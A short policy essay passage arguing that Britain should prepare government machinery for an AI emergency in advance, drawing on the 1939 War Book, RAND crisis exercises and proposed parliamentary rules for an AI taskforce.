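Britain's preparations for war in 1939 are a better argument for acting early. The government had a War Book, which set out what each department should do when war came. Its designers assumed that people with no previous experience of it could carry it out. A Home Office official of the time, quoted in Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (2026), said this assumption "proved to be fallacious". Mason is writing about defence in general, but the point applies to AI. A team that first meets the companies, the intelligence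 agencies and the prime minister during a crisis will lose time learning how they work.

RAND, an American research institute, ran six exercises, described in its *Infinite Potential*, in which participants received intelligence reports about an imagined AI emergency and had to recommend what the president should do. Such exercises cost little and need no new agency, and they might show whether officials would know whom to ask for technical advice.

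Mason also argues, in a later article, that any exceptional power should follow rules that Parliament has agreed in normal times. He has in mind the Defence Readiness Bill, which the government plans to introduce in 2027. Parliament could decide in advance which departments an AI taskforce may direct, for how long, and which minister answers for its decisions. The taskforce could still act quickly, and the public would know who was responsible if it acted badly.
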